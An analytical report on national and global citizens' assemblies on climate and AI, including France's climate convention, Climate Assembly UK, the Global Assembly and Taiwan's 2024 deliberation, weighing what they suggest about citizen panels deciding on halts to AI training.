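France and Britain each held a national assembly on climate change in 2019–20. Neither country guaranteed a referendum on the recommendations, so politicians would decide what to do with them. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, promised that the French proposals would go forward "without filter", whereas the British assembly was meant only to inform members of parliament. In one respect, climate policy is more similar to a halt in AI training than abortion is, because assembly members had to start from scientific findings that they could not check themselves.

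### The French convention

In 2018 a planned rise in France's carbon tax set off the Yellow Vest protests, and the government dropped it. In April 2019, Macron announced a Citizens' Convention for Climate, hosted by the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a consultative assembly of interest groups. CESE's *Après 8 mois de travail, la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020) gives the convention's mandate as finding measures to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice".

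The 150 members, drawn by lot, matched the population on sex, age, education, occupation, region and type of settlement. Unlike South Korea's committee, which had matched its panel on opinions about the reactors, the organisers did not match members on opinions about climate policy. Demski, Cherry and colleagues (2025) report in *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* that the members were more favourable to climate policies than the French public. The members met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, mostly in five groups on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production.

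About 130 experts spoke to the members, who also had a technical support group of 14 and a team of seven lawyers. This was roughly one specialist per member, but the members did not always follow their advice. Experts repeatedly recommended a carbon tax, and at first a small majority of members privately agreed. A few members then objected angrily in a full session, and the organisers cancelled the planned discussion of the tax. This shows that lay members can resist expert advice, but perhaps also that a vocal few can speak for everyone else. Demski and colleagues found it unclear whether the wider group wanted the discussion cancelled, and they were surprised by how little facilitation there was.

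The convention's lawyers turned the proposals into draft laws and regulations, and members could reject any draft that misrepresented the proposals if at least 15 voted against it. Sixty-eight members took part, and they rejected 5 of the 95 texts. Irish citizens had no such vote in 2024, when the government rewrote their proposals on care and the family. But the French members could reject only the lawyers' drafts, not the bill the government wrote later.

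CESE's interests as host may also have affected the results. Macron had talked of replacing it with a new chamber, and it held seven of the 15 permanent seats on the committee that ran the convention. The final report recommended a larger role for CESE, although this recommendation had no obvious connection with greenhouse gases.

### What "without filter" meant

In April 2019 Macron promised to submit the convention's results, without filter, to a vote in parliament or a referendum, or to apply them directly as regulations. When the members first met that October, the prime minister told them that the government and parliament were filters that nobody could bypass. The members delivered 149 proposals on 21 June 2020. Eight days later Macron accepted all but three and promised to send the accepted ones to parliament "unfiltered", along with an extra €15 billion for climate policy over two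 years, according to a report reposted by Equality by Lot (2020). He rejected a 110 km/h speed limit on motorways, a 4% levy on large dividends, and a change to the constitution's preamble that would have put the environment ahead of other rights.

*The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) calls this a promise the state could not keep. That is right about the outcome, because no president can make parliament pass a text unchanged. Macron supported a referendum on adding climate protection to Article 1 of the constitution, which 85% of the members had wanted, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly*. But both chambers must agree on the wording of such an amendment before a referendum can be held, and the Senate would not accept the members' version, so the referendum never took place.

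However, Macron could have kept a narrower promise. The government could have introduced the citizens' drafts as written and let parliament amend them in public, so everyone could see who changed what. Instead, ministries negotiated over the proposals with industry before the bill reached parliament. Assemblée nationale (2021) records that members of the convention did testify to the committee examining the bill, but by then they were commenting on the government's text.

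Hélène Landemore, who attended the convention as a researcher, draws a different lesson in demnext's *Politics Without Politicians*. She calls the convention the most ambitious French assembly so far and argues that purely advisory assemblies are "too weak". The promise led members to work as legislators and produce detailed drafts instead of general advice, but it also gave them more reason to feel cheated afterwards.

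In South Korea, President Moon had promised to obey a panel on one decision that his government could carry out by itself. Macron made a similar promise about 149 proposals, many of which he had no power to enact. A government's promise to follow a citizens' panel on a halt to AI training would mean little unless that government had the legal power to impose or lift the halt.

### The advertising ban, from draft to law

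The idea of restricting advertising came from the 28-member consumption group. By the third weekend the group had eight possible measures, and members scored each from 1 (low priority) to 5 (high). Regulating advertising averaged 3.29, the lowest of the eight, but the group kept it and dropped three higher-scoring measures on waste and textiles.

Lawyers commented on the wording after the fourth weekend, and businesses and other interested parties gave their views at the fifth. The final proposal had three parts: a ban in every medium on advertising the products that emit the most greenhouse gases; strict limits on advertising that people cannot avoid seeing; and labels encouraging people to consume less. The whole convention approved it with 89.6% in favour, the lowest support in the five votes on consumption. Members had to accept or reject all three parts together, so the vote does not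 show how many of them wanted the ban itself.

The Climate and Resilience Law of August 2021 banned advertising for fossil fuels and, from 2028, for the most polluting new cars, but not for flights. The citizens had put the issue on the agenda and asked for a much broader ban. Whether the government "implemented" their proposal therefore depends on how strictly one defines the word.

### Why the counts disagree

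In early 2021 the government said that it had implemented 75 proposals and was implementing another 71, according to a news report carried by Modern Ghana. Those 146 proposals were all but the three that Macron had refused. Other counts were much lower.

| Who counted | Result |
|---|---|
| French government, early 2021 | 75 implemented, 71 under way |
| Carbone 4, a climate consultancy | 18 adopted unchanged, 105 in part, 26 left out |
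| Bourdeaud and Ollivier, activists for democratic reform | 15 effectively implemented |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, independent researchers, 2025 | 20% implemented, 51% modified or partial, 22% abandoned or not yet implemented |

The most careful of these counts is by Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*. They conclude that the convention had more effect than people generally assume. But their figures could support a claim that the government had acted on 71% of the proposals or that it had honoured only 20%. Bourdeaud and Ollivier, in *What to learn from three French Citizens’ Assemblies*, give a lower total, about 10%.

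The railway proposal shows how the disagreements arise. The citizens wanted an extra €1.1 billion of investment a year until 2027. The government announced €4.75 billion, but only €650 million of it was new money, according to Réseau Action Climat (2020), a network of environmental groups. That would have paid for about seven months of the requested increase. The network's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists twelve measures that it thought should have been in the 2021 budget but were missing, and gives the government's view that they were wholly or partly done. For one of these, on compostable packaging, the government pointed to €80 million to help local authorities handle food and garden waste.

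Not every change to a proposal weakens it, though. The members wanted a carbon score on every product, and the bill replaced it with a broader environmental label. Two of the convention's own expert advisers saw some merit in this, since a label that counted only carbon might encourage products that harm the environment in other ways (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, *Tableau du Groupe d'appui*, 2021).

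When the members met again in February 2021, they marked the government out of ten. They gave it an average of 2.5 for how far its decisions brought France closer to the 40% cut in emissions, according to Natura Sciences. Its treatment of their proposals scored slightly higher, from 3.4 for housing to 4.1 for governance, according to *Citizen's panel slams French government response to reducing emissions*, a report reposted by plawiuk (2021). About 120 of the 150 members had registered for the session, but even if the other 30 had all given ten, the average mark on emissions would have been only about 4.

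None of the counts weights the proposals by importance, so compulsory home insulation has the same weight as a change to the school curriculum. Berghmans (2024), a researcher at a French environmental think tank, reports that nobody could calculate the effect on the 40% target. A halt trigger would be easier to judge, because it either stops a training run or does not. Partial adoption would also be worth much less, because a weakened trigger might never stop a run.

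### Britain's narrower task

Climate Assembly UK met over six weekends between January and May 2020, the last three online because of the pandemic. Six House of Commons committees commissioned it to work out how the country should get to net zero emissions by 2050, as the law already required. According to Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero*, the committees aimed to use the results to scrutinise the government, which is a much smaller promise than Macron's. The assembly's budget was about a tenth of the French one (Carnegie Endowment, 2020).

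The British assembly's 108 members, aged 16 to 79, heard from 47 speakers. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that the organisers matched the members to the population on concern about climate change as well as on the usual traits. This should have made them more typical of the public than the French members. But the British members had less freedom, because experts had written most of the options in advance.

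For road and rail travel, a subgroup of about 36 members chose between three visions of the future. Their votes split evenly between two, which the final report combined into a ban on new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–35 and a cut in car use of 2–5% per decade. This became one of the assembly's best-known recommendations, although no member had voted for that combination. A group of 36 is also too small to settle a close question, because the margin of error on an evenly split vote is about 16 percentage points.

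Some of the members' reasons also came straight from the experts. One speaker's slide said that "air quality will also improve quickly", and the report listed almost the same words as a benefit that members had identified. Demski and colleagues found several such cases. The members may well have agreed with the slides, but the report is weak evidence that they reached these views independently. If an assembly reviewed a halt ruling, a sceptical developer would look for this kind of copying in its report.

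Neither the government nor the committees formally responded to the assembly, though the committees endorsed its report and opened further inquiries, including the BEIS Committee's *Findings of the Report of Climate Assembly UK*. In November 2020 the government announced that sales of new petrol and diesel cars would end in 2030, which fitted the assembly's recommendation. But the government had already said in February, before the members voted on travel, that it wanted to end these sales by 2035 or earlier, so the assembly deserves little of the credit. Parliament had promised little and broadly kept its word, so the British members had less reason to be bitter than the French.

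### What the members took as given

Members of both assemblies decided how to cut emissions and how to share the burden fairly. They did not decide whether the climate was warming, which scientists explained to them, or how quickly emissions had to fall, which governments had fixed in advance. French members, for instance, wanted to make home insulation compulsory but cover the whole cost for people who could not afford it. British members made fairness one of their main principles, even though their question did not mention it. The French members' rejection of the carbon tax also shows that a panel can accept experts' account of a problem without accepting their preferred solution.

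A halt procedure could divide the work similarly. Experts would find out what a model can do, and citizens would judge questions that expertise does little to settle, such as what work may continue during a halt and who should bear the cost.

But the emissions targets also depended on a judgment about how much damage is acceptable. Scientists can estimate the damage from a given amount of warming, but politicians in both countries had decided how much to accept. The equivalent decision for AI, and the one many advocates most want to give to citizens, is the level of harm at which training must stop. The climate assemblies therefore provide little evidence that citizens would set that level well. British members voted on two proposals to reach net zero before 2050, and neither won a majority, but nobody had given them evidence for an earlier date. Citizens setting a halt trigger would need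 to hear the case for several levels of risk, including levels that the government and the experts did not favour.

### Stronger measures than governments adopt

Climate assemblies usually recommend more than governments are willing to do. Luxembourg's assembly called for stronger measures, and Ireland's wanted a tax on farm emissions that no government has introduced. In France, Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred proposals based on incentives to those based on regulation, and responded better to more detailed proposals.

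One possible reason is that people who care about the climate are more likely to volunteer. Taking part also changes people. *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a review of 25 academic publications by the British research centre CAST, reports that members of several assemblies said the experience left them more concerned. Members also do not have to win an election or face the industries that would pay. Yet the French members seem to have been not far from public opinion. Polling in 2020 found that 74% of the public approved of the convention's main proposals, and the only one people rejected was the lower motorway speed limit. However, approving of a measure in a poll is easier than paying for it. British members were also fairly cautious about travel, and the least popular of their three visions was the one with the largest cut in car use.

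CAST concludes that few national climate assemblies have clearly affected policy, partly because governments have no established way of handling the recommendations, though it warns that some effects take years to appear. WRI's *Citizens’ Assemblies and the Climate Emergency* finds more influence at the local level. But in a European survey reported by Griessler (2026), only 9.4% of respondents said that city officials had developed climate policies with input from citizens or other interested groups. A study of 57 German citizens' councils found only marginal direct effects, according to Table.Media's *Climate Citizens’ Councils* (2025), but the climate movement that commissioned the study was promoting its own citizens' council.

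A recommendation to halt AI training would call for the strictest kind of regulation, with the cost falling on a few powerful companies, so the French experience suggests that a government would be reluctant to adopt it. An assembly could improve the recommendation's chances by specifying in detail what would trigger a halt, and by staying in existence to defend the proposal. Brussels and Milan both set up permanent climate assemblies in 2023, and the French members formed an association, Les 150, to track what the government did with each of their proposals.

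## The Global Assembly of 2021 and its successor

National climate assemblies each advised the politicians of one country. A dangerous AI system could harm people everywhere, and most of them live in countries with no power over the companies that build it. In 2021 a coalition of civil-society groups tried to consult the whole world through the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which brought 100 people together online to discuss how humanity could respond "in a fair and effective way". No government or international body had asked for the assembly. It is the closest precedent for the global assembly on AI that Landemore and Tang proposed in September 2026.

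### Choosing 100 people from the whole world

Nobody keeps a list of the world's adults, so the organisers drew locations first and then people. In the summer of 2021 they used an algorithm and NASA data on population density to pick 100 points on the map, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. Densely populated regions were more likely to receive a point, and a cap limited how many the most populous countries could get. The points fell in 49 countries. China and India had 18 each, the United States had five, and 38 countries had one each.

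Near each point, the organisers looked for a community host, a local organisation such as a library, sports club or faith group. Each host searched within 200 kilometres for a handful of candidates, ideally by knocking on doors or talking to people in the street. The hosts found 675 candidates in total. A second lottery then picked one person from each point so that the 100 members closely matched the world's population on sex, age, education and opinion about climate change. For example, 32% of members did not think climate change was a global crisis, compared with a target of about 33%. According to UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, 70% of the members lived on $10 a day or less.

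Recruitment was less random than this suggests. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) reports that hosts were supposed to recruit people at least two degrees of separation away, but several invited friends, colleagues or relatives of acquaintances. Some had to, because Covid lockdowns ruled out door-knocking. A host in a Latin American city refused to approach strangers for fear of crime. The second lottery could correct the pool's age balance, but not a bias towards people who already knew someone in a civil-society group.

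Hosts under authoritarian governments also found it hard to invite randomly chosen people to a political event. This would be a serious problem for an assembly on AI, because a lottery weighted by population would give China almost a fifth of the seats. If the American government suspected that Chinese hosts had picked politically reliable people, it would have little reason to believe the assembly was independent.

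The evaluation by Nicole Curato and colleagues is the main source on how the assembly worked. It was not wholly independent, because Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees and Curato's research centre was a founding partner. This makes its criticisms more convincing than its praise. The evaluators also chose to interview mainly disadvantaged members, so the difficulties they describe were probably less common among other members.

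### Sixty-eight hours online

The members met for 68 hours in 20 sessions between 7 October and 18 December 2021. They spent most of that time in groups of four to six people from nearby time zones, and each group had a facilitator and a notetaker. The members spoke at least 13 languages, and 64% needed an interpreter to follow the discussion in English. If an interpreter had to repeat every remark, each member of a group of five could speak for at most 18 minutes in a three-hour session, instead of 36.

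Interpreters often reduced a long story to one sentence. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that another member's interpreter was giving his own opinions instead of that member's. Most of the members whom Curato and colleagues interviewed had trouble with their internet connections, and some borrowed generators because the power kept failing. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and interpreter, then went back to work a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

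The organisers had hoped to raise $1.2 million but received $972,535, mostly from charitable foundations, according to their report, Global Assembly (2022). Each member received $600, or about $9 per hour of meetings. This was generous where people earn less than $10 a day, but some members had to spend the money on equipment or a safe place to take part. Stipends made up about 6% of the money raised. The whole project cost very little compared with training a frontier AI model, so money would hardly be an obstacle to repeating it.

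### What the discussions left out

Members learned a good deal, but they argued less than the organisers had hoped. Many treated the assembly as a school, with the facilitators as teachers and the experts as the source of correct answers. Most experts gave pre-recorded talks, so members could rarely question them. Curato and colleagues quote a member from Central Africa who trusted only the experts and the facilitator, and would not accept anything from other members.

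Politeness also limited discussion. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to complain about a Chinese-owned coal plant on their home island but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member of the group. American and Chinese members of an assembly on AI might be just as tactful and avoid discussing which country was racing ahead, which is the subject they would most need to discuss.

Nearly a third of the members had said climate change was not a global crisis, yet the evaluators heard no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. The recruiters' question may partly explain this. Many members felt they had known too little to answer it, and a person can accept that the climate is changing without calling it a crisis. But some doubters may have deferred to the experts. An AI assembly could likewise recruit the right share of people who think the danger is exaggerated and still never hear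 their case.

A nine-member committee of experts chose the question and the speakers. It focused on what the world could do within five years, so it set aside degrowth, the idea that rich countries should stop pursuing economic growth. It also paid much more attention to cutting emissions than to adaptation, or preparing for the damage from climate change, although adaptation matters most in poor countries. Curato and colleagues found much the same gaps in the members' discussions as in the committee's. They could not prove that the committee caused the gaps in the members' discussions, but members with little prior knowledge are unlikely to raise an option that nobody has described to them.

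About 85% of the members came from outside the rich countries, but six of the ten people in the main organising group were based in Europe. The organisers gave facilitators a detailed script, and some facilitators did not know why it covered certain topics and not others.

### The People's Declaration and the negotiators

The assembly's timetable depended on COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. After two weeks of learning, the members had ten days to draft a People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth, which they presented on 1 November. They then followed the summit online, revised the text in December and approved the final version on 18 December, five weeks after the summit ended.

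The declaration makes seven main demands. Members wanted governments to enforce the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and to share the burden according to each country's means and past emissions. They wanted people at every level to take part in climate decisions, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to include a right to a healthy environment. They also called for laws against ecocide (the severe destruction of nature), climate education in schools, and help for poorer people and countries during the move to clean energy. The organisers' summary contains no dates or sums of money. Members seem to have backed the demand on ecocide because they thought it was fair, without looking closely at how such a law would work.

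António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, endorsed the assembly, and Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, spoke at the launch of its declaration. The assembly's organisers also spoke at five events in the part of the summit reserved for accredited visitors, but outside the negotiations. Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the declaration influenced climate policy. The negotiators had not commissioned it and had no duty to respond. Two of the organisers later conceded that its effect on the summit was probably limited.

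Some organisers never expected governments to listen and were more interested in showing that a global assembly was possible. The question was also so broad that the answers were easy to ignore. One member of the expert committee thought that citizens could offer "moral guidance" but not detailed policy. The evaluators suggest asking about a single item on the negotiators' agenda instead. If a global assembly on AI declared that developers must put safety first, the companies that signed the White House accord would probably applaud. They would find it harder to applaud and then ignore a statement of how likely a disaster must be before training stops.

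### One seat for 80 million people

The assembly had 100 seats for almost eight billion people, or one for about every 80 million. Roughly three-quarters of the world's countries had no member. Mexico, Japan and Vietnam each have more than 80 million people and had none, while Singapore, with fewer than six million, had one. Haiti and the Pacific islands, among the places most exposed to climate change, had no members either.

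Such gaps are normal in a lottery of this size. If a country has a share *p* of the world's population and the organisers draw *n* seats independently, the chance that it gets none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A country with 1% of the world's population therefore has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting no seats in an assembly of 100. The table shows how much a larger assembly would help. The margin of error is for an evenly divided vote, treating the members as a simple random sample.

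| Seats | People per seat | Margin of error | Chance that a country of 10 million has no member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 million | 10 points | 88% |
| 300 | 27 million | 6 points | 69% |
| 1,000 | 8 million | 3 points | 29% |

The organisers hope eventually to run an assembly of 1,000 people. Even 100 can give a rough estimate of what people worldwide would think after studying a question, but not of what people in individual countries would. The margin of error for India's 18 members was about 23 percentage points, and a single member from Nepal gives almost no information about opinion there.

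The Global Assembly's members and organisers gave different accounts of whom the members represented. In Global Assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*, the members wrote that the lottery had selected them "to represent the interests of the citizens". But the organisers' definition of a member, which Curato and colleagues reproduce, says that members represented only themselves and resembled the world's population only as a group. The organisers' account is much easier to defend, since the world's citizens had not authorised these 100 people to act for them and could not remove them.

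Defenders reply that no existing body does better. John Dryzek, a political theorist who wrote the foreword to the evaluation, compares the assembly with the real alternatives, which are haphazard UN consultations and campaign groups run largely from rich countries. Global Assembly adds that national assemblies tend to overlook foreigners. When members of Climate Assembly UK ranked 26 principles, global fairness came 19th. An American assembly on AI might likewise think mainly about harm to Americans.

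This is a good reason for governments to listen to a global assembly, but a weaker reason to let it decide. Suppose that 80 of 100 members approved a trigger for halting AI training and all five Americans voted against it. The vote would be decent evidence of what people worldwide would want if they were informed. But the American government, which has more power than any other over the leading developers, would be very unlikely to treat it as binding.

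### The permanent assembly

In September 2024 about 40 organisations launched a successor, the Global Citizens' Assembly. Democracy Without Borders reported that it would have 300 members and that Brazil planned to put it "at the heart of COP30", the climate summit held in Belém in November 2025. The Brazilian hosts announced a "Citizens' Track" at the summit that would link thousands of local meetings to the permanent assembly. According to their press release, *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (PR Newswire, 2025), ordinary people would have a direct and formal role in climate policy for the first time.

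The assembly first met on 17 January 2026, eight weeks after that announcement. It had 105 members instead of 300, and they met online for 42 hours, much less than in 2021. Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* notes that the organisers gave regions threatened by climate change slightly more than their share of seats, which partly answers the complaint about Haiti and the Pacific. It is less obvious which regions would deserve extra seats in an assembly on AI, since the worst disasters could strike anywhere.

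Members considered how the world should grow and share food while tackling climate change, and produced 22 "Calls to Action", according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*. The subject was narrower than in 2021, but still huge.

The institution is permanent, but it has no standing panel of members. *The Civic Assembly*, published by Global Citizens' Assembly, shows that the search for local hosts began in September 2025, about six months before the final session. This process would be too slow for an expert body that needed citizens to ratify a halt ruling, because the organisers would first have to find 105 new people.

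### Plans for AI

The Global Citizens' Assembly describes itself as a long-term model for addressing several global problems, but it does not appear to have held an assembly on AI. Its founders already had the idea by July 2024, when a conference in Oxford on creating the permanent assembly included a workshop on how it might deal with AI, according to Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens’ Assembly*.

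The workshop was part of a study that produced five options for involving citizens later that year. In *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, Davies proposes that citizens could review AI summits and scientific reports, meet in an independent global assembly, hold separate dialogues around the world, contribute through an online system that combines many people's views, or discuss AI within assemblies that other bodies already run. The review of scientific reports comes closest to a check on experts, because citizens would respond to a specific finding. Organisers would also know the date of an annual report in advance and could recruit members in time, but they would have no such notice of a halt ruling.

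The UN now has a regular forum that such a panel could address. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and brought governments, companies, academics and campaigners together for two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The Citizens' Track on AI, a separate campaign from the Brazilian climate track, published a white paper that month and then sent recommendations for the next dialogue. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, which local groups organise themselves.

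Community assemblies can reach far more people than an assembly of 100 chosen by lottery. In 2021, about 1,300 people in at least 41 countries joined community assemblies on climate change. But these assemblies choose their own participants, so their conclusions are weaker evidence of what the public would think. And even if the campaign wins citizens a place in the UN's discussions, those discussions have no power to stop a training run.

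### The case for local assemblies

Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) object mainly to that lack of power in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that there is "no public authority with teeth" at the global level, and say it is hard to identify anything concrete that the 2021 declaration achieved. They would rather spend the money on local and regional assemblies, where citizens can advise a government that can act. Their objection is not to the method itself, since Chwalisz runs DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies.

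Verhulst and Chwalisz also think that people trust a process more when it happens near them, and that communities want different things from AI. For example, one country might welcome AI diagnosis in its hospitals while another might not. They cite a database of 153 local initiatives on AI, which shows that local governments are active but doesn't show whether they follow citizens' advice. The mixed record of local climate assemblies only partly supports Verhulst and Chwalisz's argument.

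Verhulst and Chwalisz's argument works well for hospitals and schools, but a city council cannot halt a training run in another country. An assembly on halting training should therefore advise a government that has the power to act. They also suggest assemblies on European Union policy, and the EU can already restrict or withdraw general-purpose models from its market. An American assembly could advise the government best placed to stop most frontier training, but it would exclude 96% of humanity. A global assembly could instead recommend how much risk the world should accept, and national assemblies in the United States and China could then decide whether to press their governments to adopt that limit. The two countries might still choose different limits, and developers in the stricter one would complain that their rivals could keep training.

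## Citizen panels on AI since 2023

Since 2023 governments, universities and AI companies have asked groups of ordinary people questions about AI, mostly about how people should use it and how governments should regulate that use. No organiser appears to have asked a panel when developers should stop training a dangerous system, so these panels are only indirect evidence about halt rulings. The most ambitious panel met online in Taiwan in 2024, and it seems to have had less influence on the law than Audrey Tang, the minister responsible, later claimed.

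### Taiwan's online assembly

Tang, who co-wrote the September 2026 essay calling for a global assembly on AI, was Taiwan's digital minister when scammers were using fake videos of celebrities to sell bogus investments on social media. The government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do. Tang says 447 people then met in groups of ten, where each had to convince the other nine before an idea could go forward. Under three ideas that Tang describes from these meetings, platforms would label an advertisement "probably scam" unless a verified person had signed it digitally, platforms would repay victims of unsigned scams in full, and the government would slow down the connection to any platform that ignored the rules. Tang says all three passed the final vote, with more than 85% of members happy with the package and the rest able to live with it. A law regulating advertising followed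 two months later, and deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94%.

Official records confirm the numbers of messages and members, but they describe a different exercise, a deliberative poll held on the afternoon of 23 March 2024. Its topic was "information integrity", which roughly means whether people can rely on what they see online. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists the four questions. The first was whether to strengthen self-regulation by large platforms or government supervision. The other three were about how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to information integrity, help users maintain it and raise standards. None of the four was specifically about scam advertisements.

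Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports the results in *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The recruitment messages produced 1,760 usable replies, a response rate below 1%. The organisers chose members from those who replied to match the population on sex, age and region, and separately recruited some people who worked in the digital industry. The members formed 44 groups, watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each, discussed a set of policy options, and sent questions to a panel of experts. Software managed the speaking time. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) records that 436 people stayed throughout and completed the surveys before and after.

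The members roughly matched Taiwan's population in sex, age and region. Tang calls them "statistically the same as the wider polity", but 88% had a university education, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for their work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workers. People who answer a government text message about AI and then join an afternoon-long video call are probably more comfortable with technology than most.

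Members rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted a score of 6 or more as agreement. After the discussion, 85.3% agreed that large platforms should be mainly responsible for protecting information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must therefore have agreed with both, although members were meant to choose between them. Rating scales let people avoid trade-offs, which would be a serious fault in a panel on halting AI training, where members would have to weigh safety against the benefits of continuing.

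The discussion changed some minds. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83% to 56%, and support for most other measures fell by a few points.

The ministry's published results do not cover Tang's three measures. Some rooms may well have suggested them, but there is no sign that participants voted on them as a package. The 85% figure is close to the results on platforms' responsibility and on heavy fines for misusing AI (85.5%), which were separate questions. Tang also summarised the outcome differently at the time. On 17 April the minister met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the transcript, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, gives three points of consensus: platforms should label AI-generated interactions and cite sources, suspend accounts that keep posting deceptive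 content, and mark AI-generated images and video so that viewers can recognise them.

### How much the assembly changed the law

| Step | Date | Days from the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Experts advise on the briefing material | 6 February 2024 | −46 |
| Assembly meets | 23 March 2024 | 0 |
| Ministry discusses the results with AI companies | 17 April 2024 | 25 |
| Cabinet approves the anti-fraud bill | 9 May 2024 | 47 |
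| Parliament passes it | 12 July 2024 | 111 |
| Act takes effect | 31 July 2024 | 130 |
| Platforms must verify advertisers | 1 January 2025 | 284 |

Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) gives the date of the cabinet's decision, and Tseng and Yang's *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments* gives the date of the vote. The advertising law therefore took almost four months to pass and more than nine to apply in full. "Two months" fits only a separate law on digital signatures, which passed in May, according to a fuller account by Tang.

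Much of the policy already existed, so even four months is less remarkable than it would be if the citizens had thought of the measures. Four days after the assembly, Tang told a group of Stanford students that the digital signature bill was in the legislature and that all three parties seemed to support it. The conversation, published by archive.tw (2024), also shows that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs already planned to make advertisers sign digitally. Before the ministry took charge of advertising platforms that April, Tang had described platforms' liability for investment scams as part of existing law, in another conversation that the ministry published.

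The Act contains weaker versions of the three ideas. According to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, platforms must verify who places and pays for an advertisement, but a digital signature is only one of several ways to do it. They may have to compensate victims if they fail in their duties, such as removing a suspected scam within 24 hours of an official notice. The government can restrict a platform's traffic only for serious or persistent violations. According to the ministry's own report, the assembly's results were in line with the draft law, a more modest claim than Tang's. The government already had a bill almost ready, and the assembly probably gave it some evidence that informed citizens would accept the bill.

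The fall in scams looks real, and the ministry's later figures show an even larger fall than Tang describes. *United Against Fraud* (2026), by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that the ministry's scans found about 388 high-risk financial advertisements a week in June 2026, down from a peak of 77,484 in 2024. Advertisements impersonating someone fell from 38,139 a week to about 670. Comparing a later average with the worst week exaggerates the decline somewhat, but the decline is too large for that to explain it. The ministry also opened a fraud-reporting website in September 2024, so the Act may not be the only cause. Platforms still receive notices to remove more than 20,000 pieces of fraudulent content a month, so it is too early to call the problem "all but solved", as Tang does. The decline is evidence that the policy worked, but Taiwan might well have adopted the same policy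 without the assembly.

### Belgium, Switzerland and Scotland

Belgium used its presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024 to convene a citizens' panel on AI. Its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, ran the panel and says it chose AI because the topic had become so prominent. According to AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event*, 60 randomly selected Belgians met over three weekends between February and April to discuss how AI should develop in the EU.

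The panel's members produced nine key messages. The first, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), was that AI should help workers without replacing them. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, one of the organisers, stresses that members gave a vision of what is desirable instead of a list of recommendations. This makes it almost impossible to say whether anyone followed their advice. France's climate convention, by contrast, made proposals specific enough for people to argue over how many the government had adopted.

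Politicians and companies received the messages at an event on 25 May. Press Club Brussels noted that the panel's concerns about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment went further than the EU's AI Act. But the European Parliament had passed the Act on 13 March, while the panel was still meeting, so the members were too late to influence it.

The Swiss assembly had more freedom to choose its subject. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland (*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 were willing to take part. The organisers drew 40 of them, partly correcting for the volunteers' higher level of education, and the members met for four days in November 2025. They chose five issues and made 20 proposals, including a federal office for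 AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit AI ethics and a task force against cybercrime.

None of the proposals was about halting AI training, even though 63% of the Swiss people surveyed were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members did call for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. The experts they heard spoke mainly about how AI works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. As in the Global Assembly of 2021, the choice of speakers probably limited what members proposed. A national assembly in a country with few frontier developers may also prefer to focus on matters that its own government controls.

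The EPFL AI Center presents the proposals as a basis for academic and political reflection, so the authorities are free to ignore them. The centre also organised the assembly, helped pay for it and supplied its main expert. Members nevertheless rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and on average their view of AI became more favourable during the assembly.

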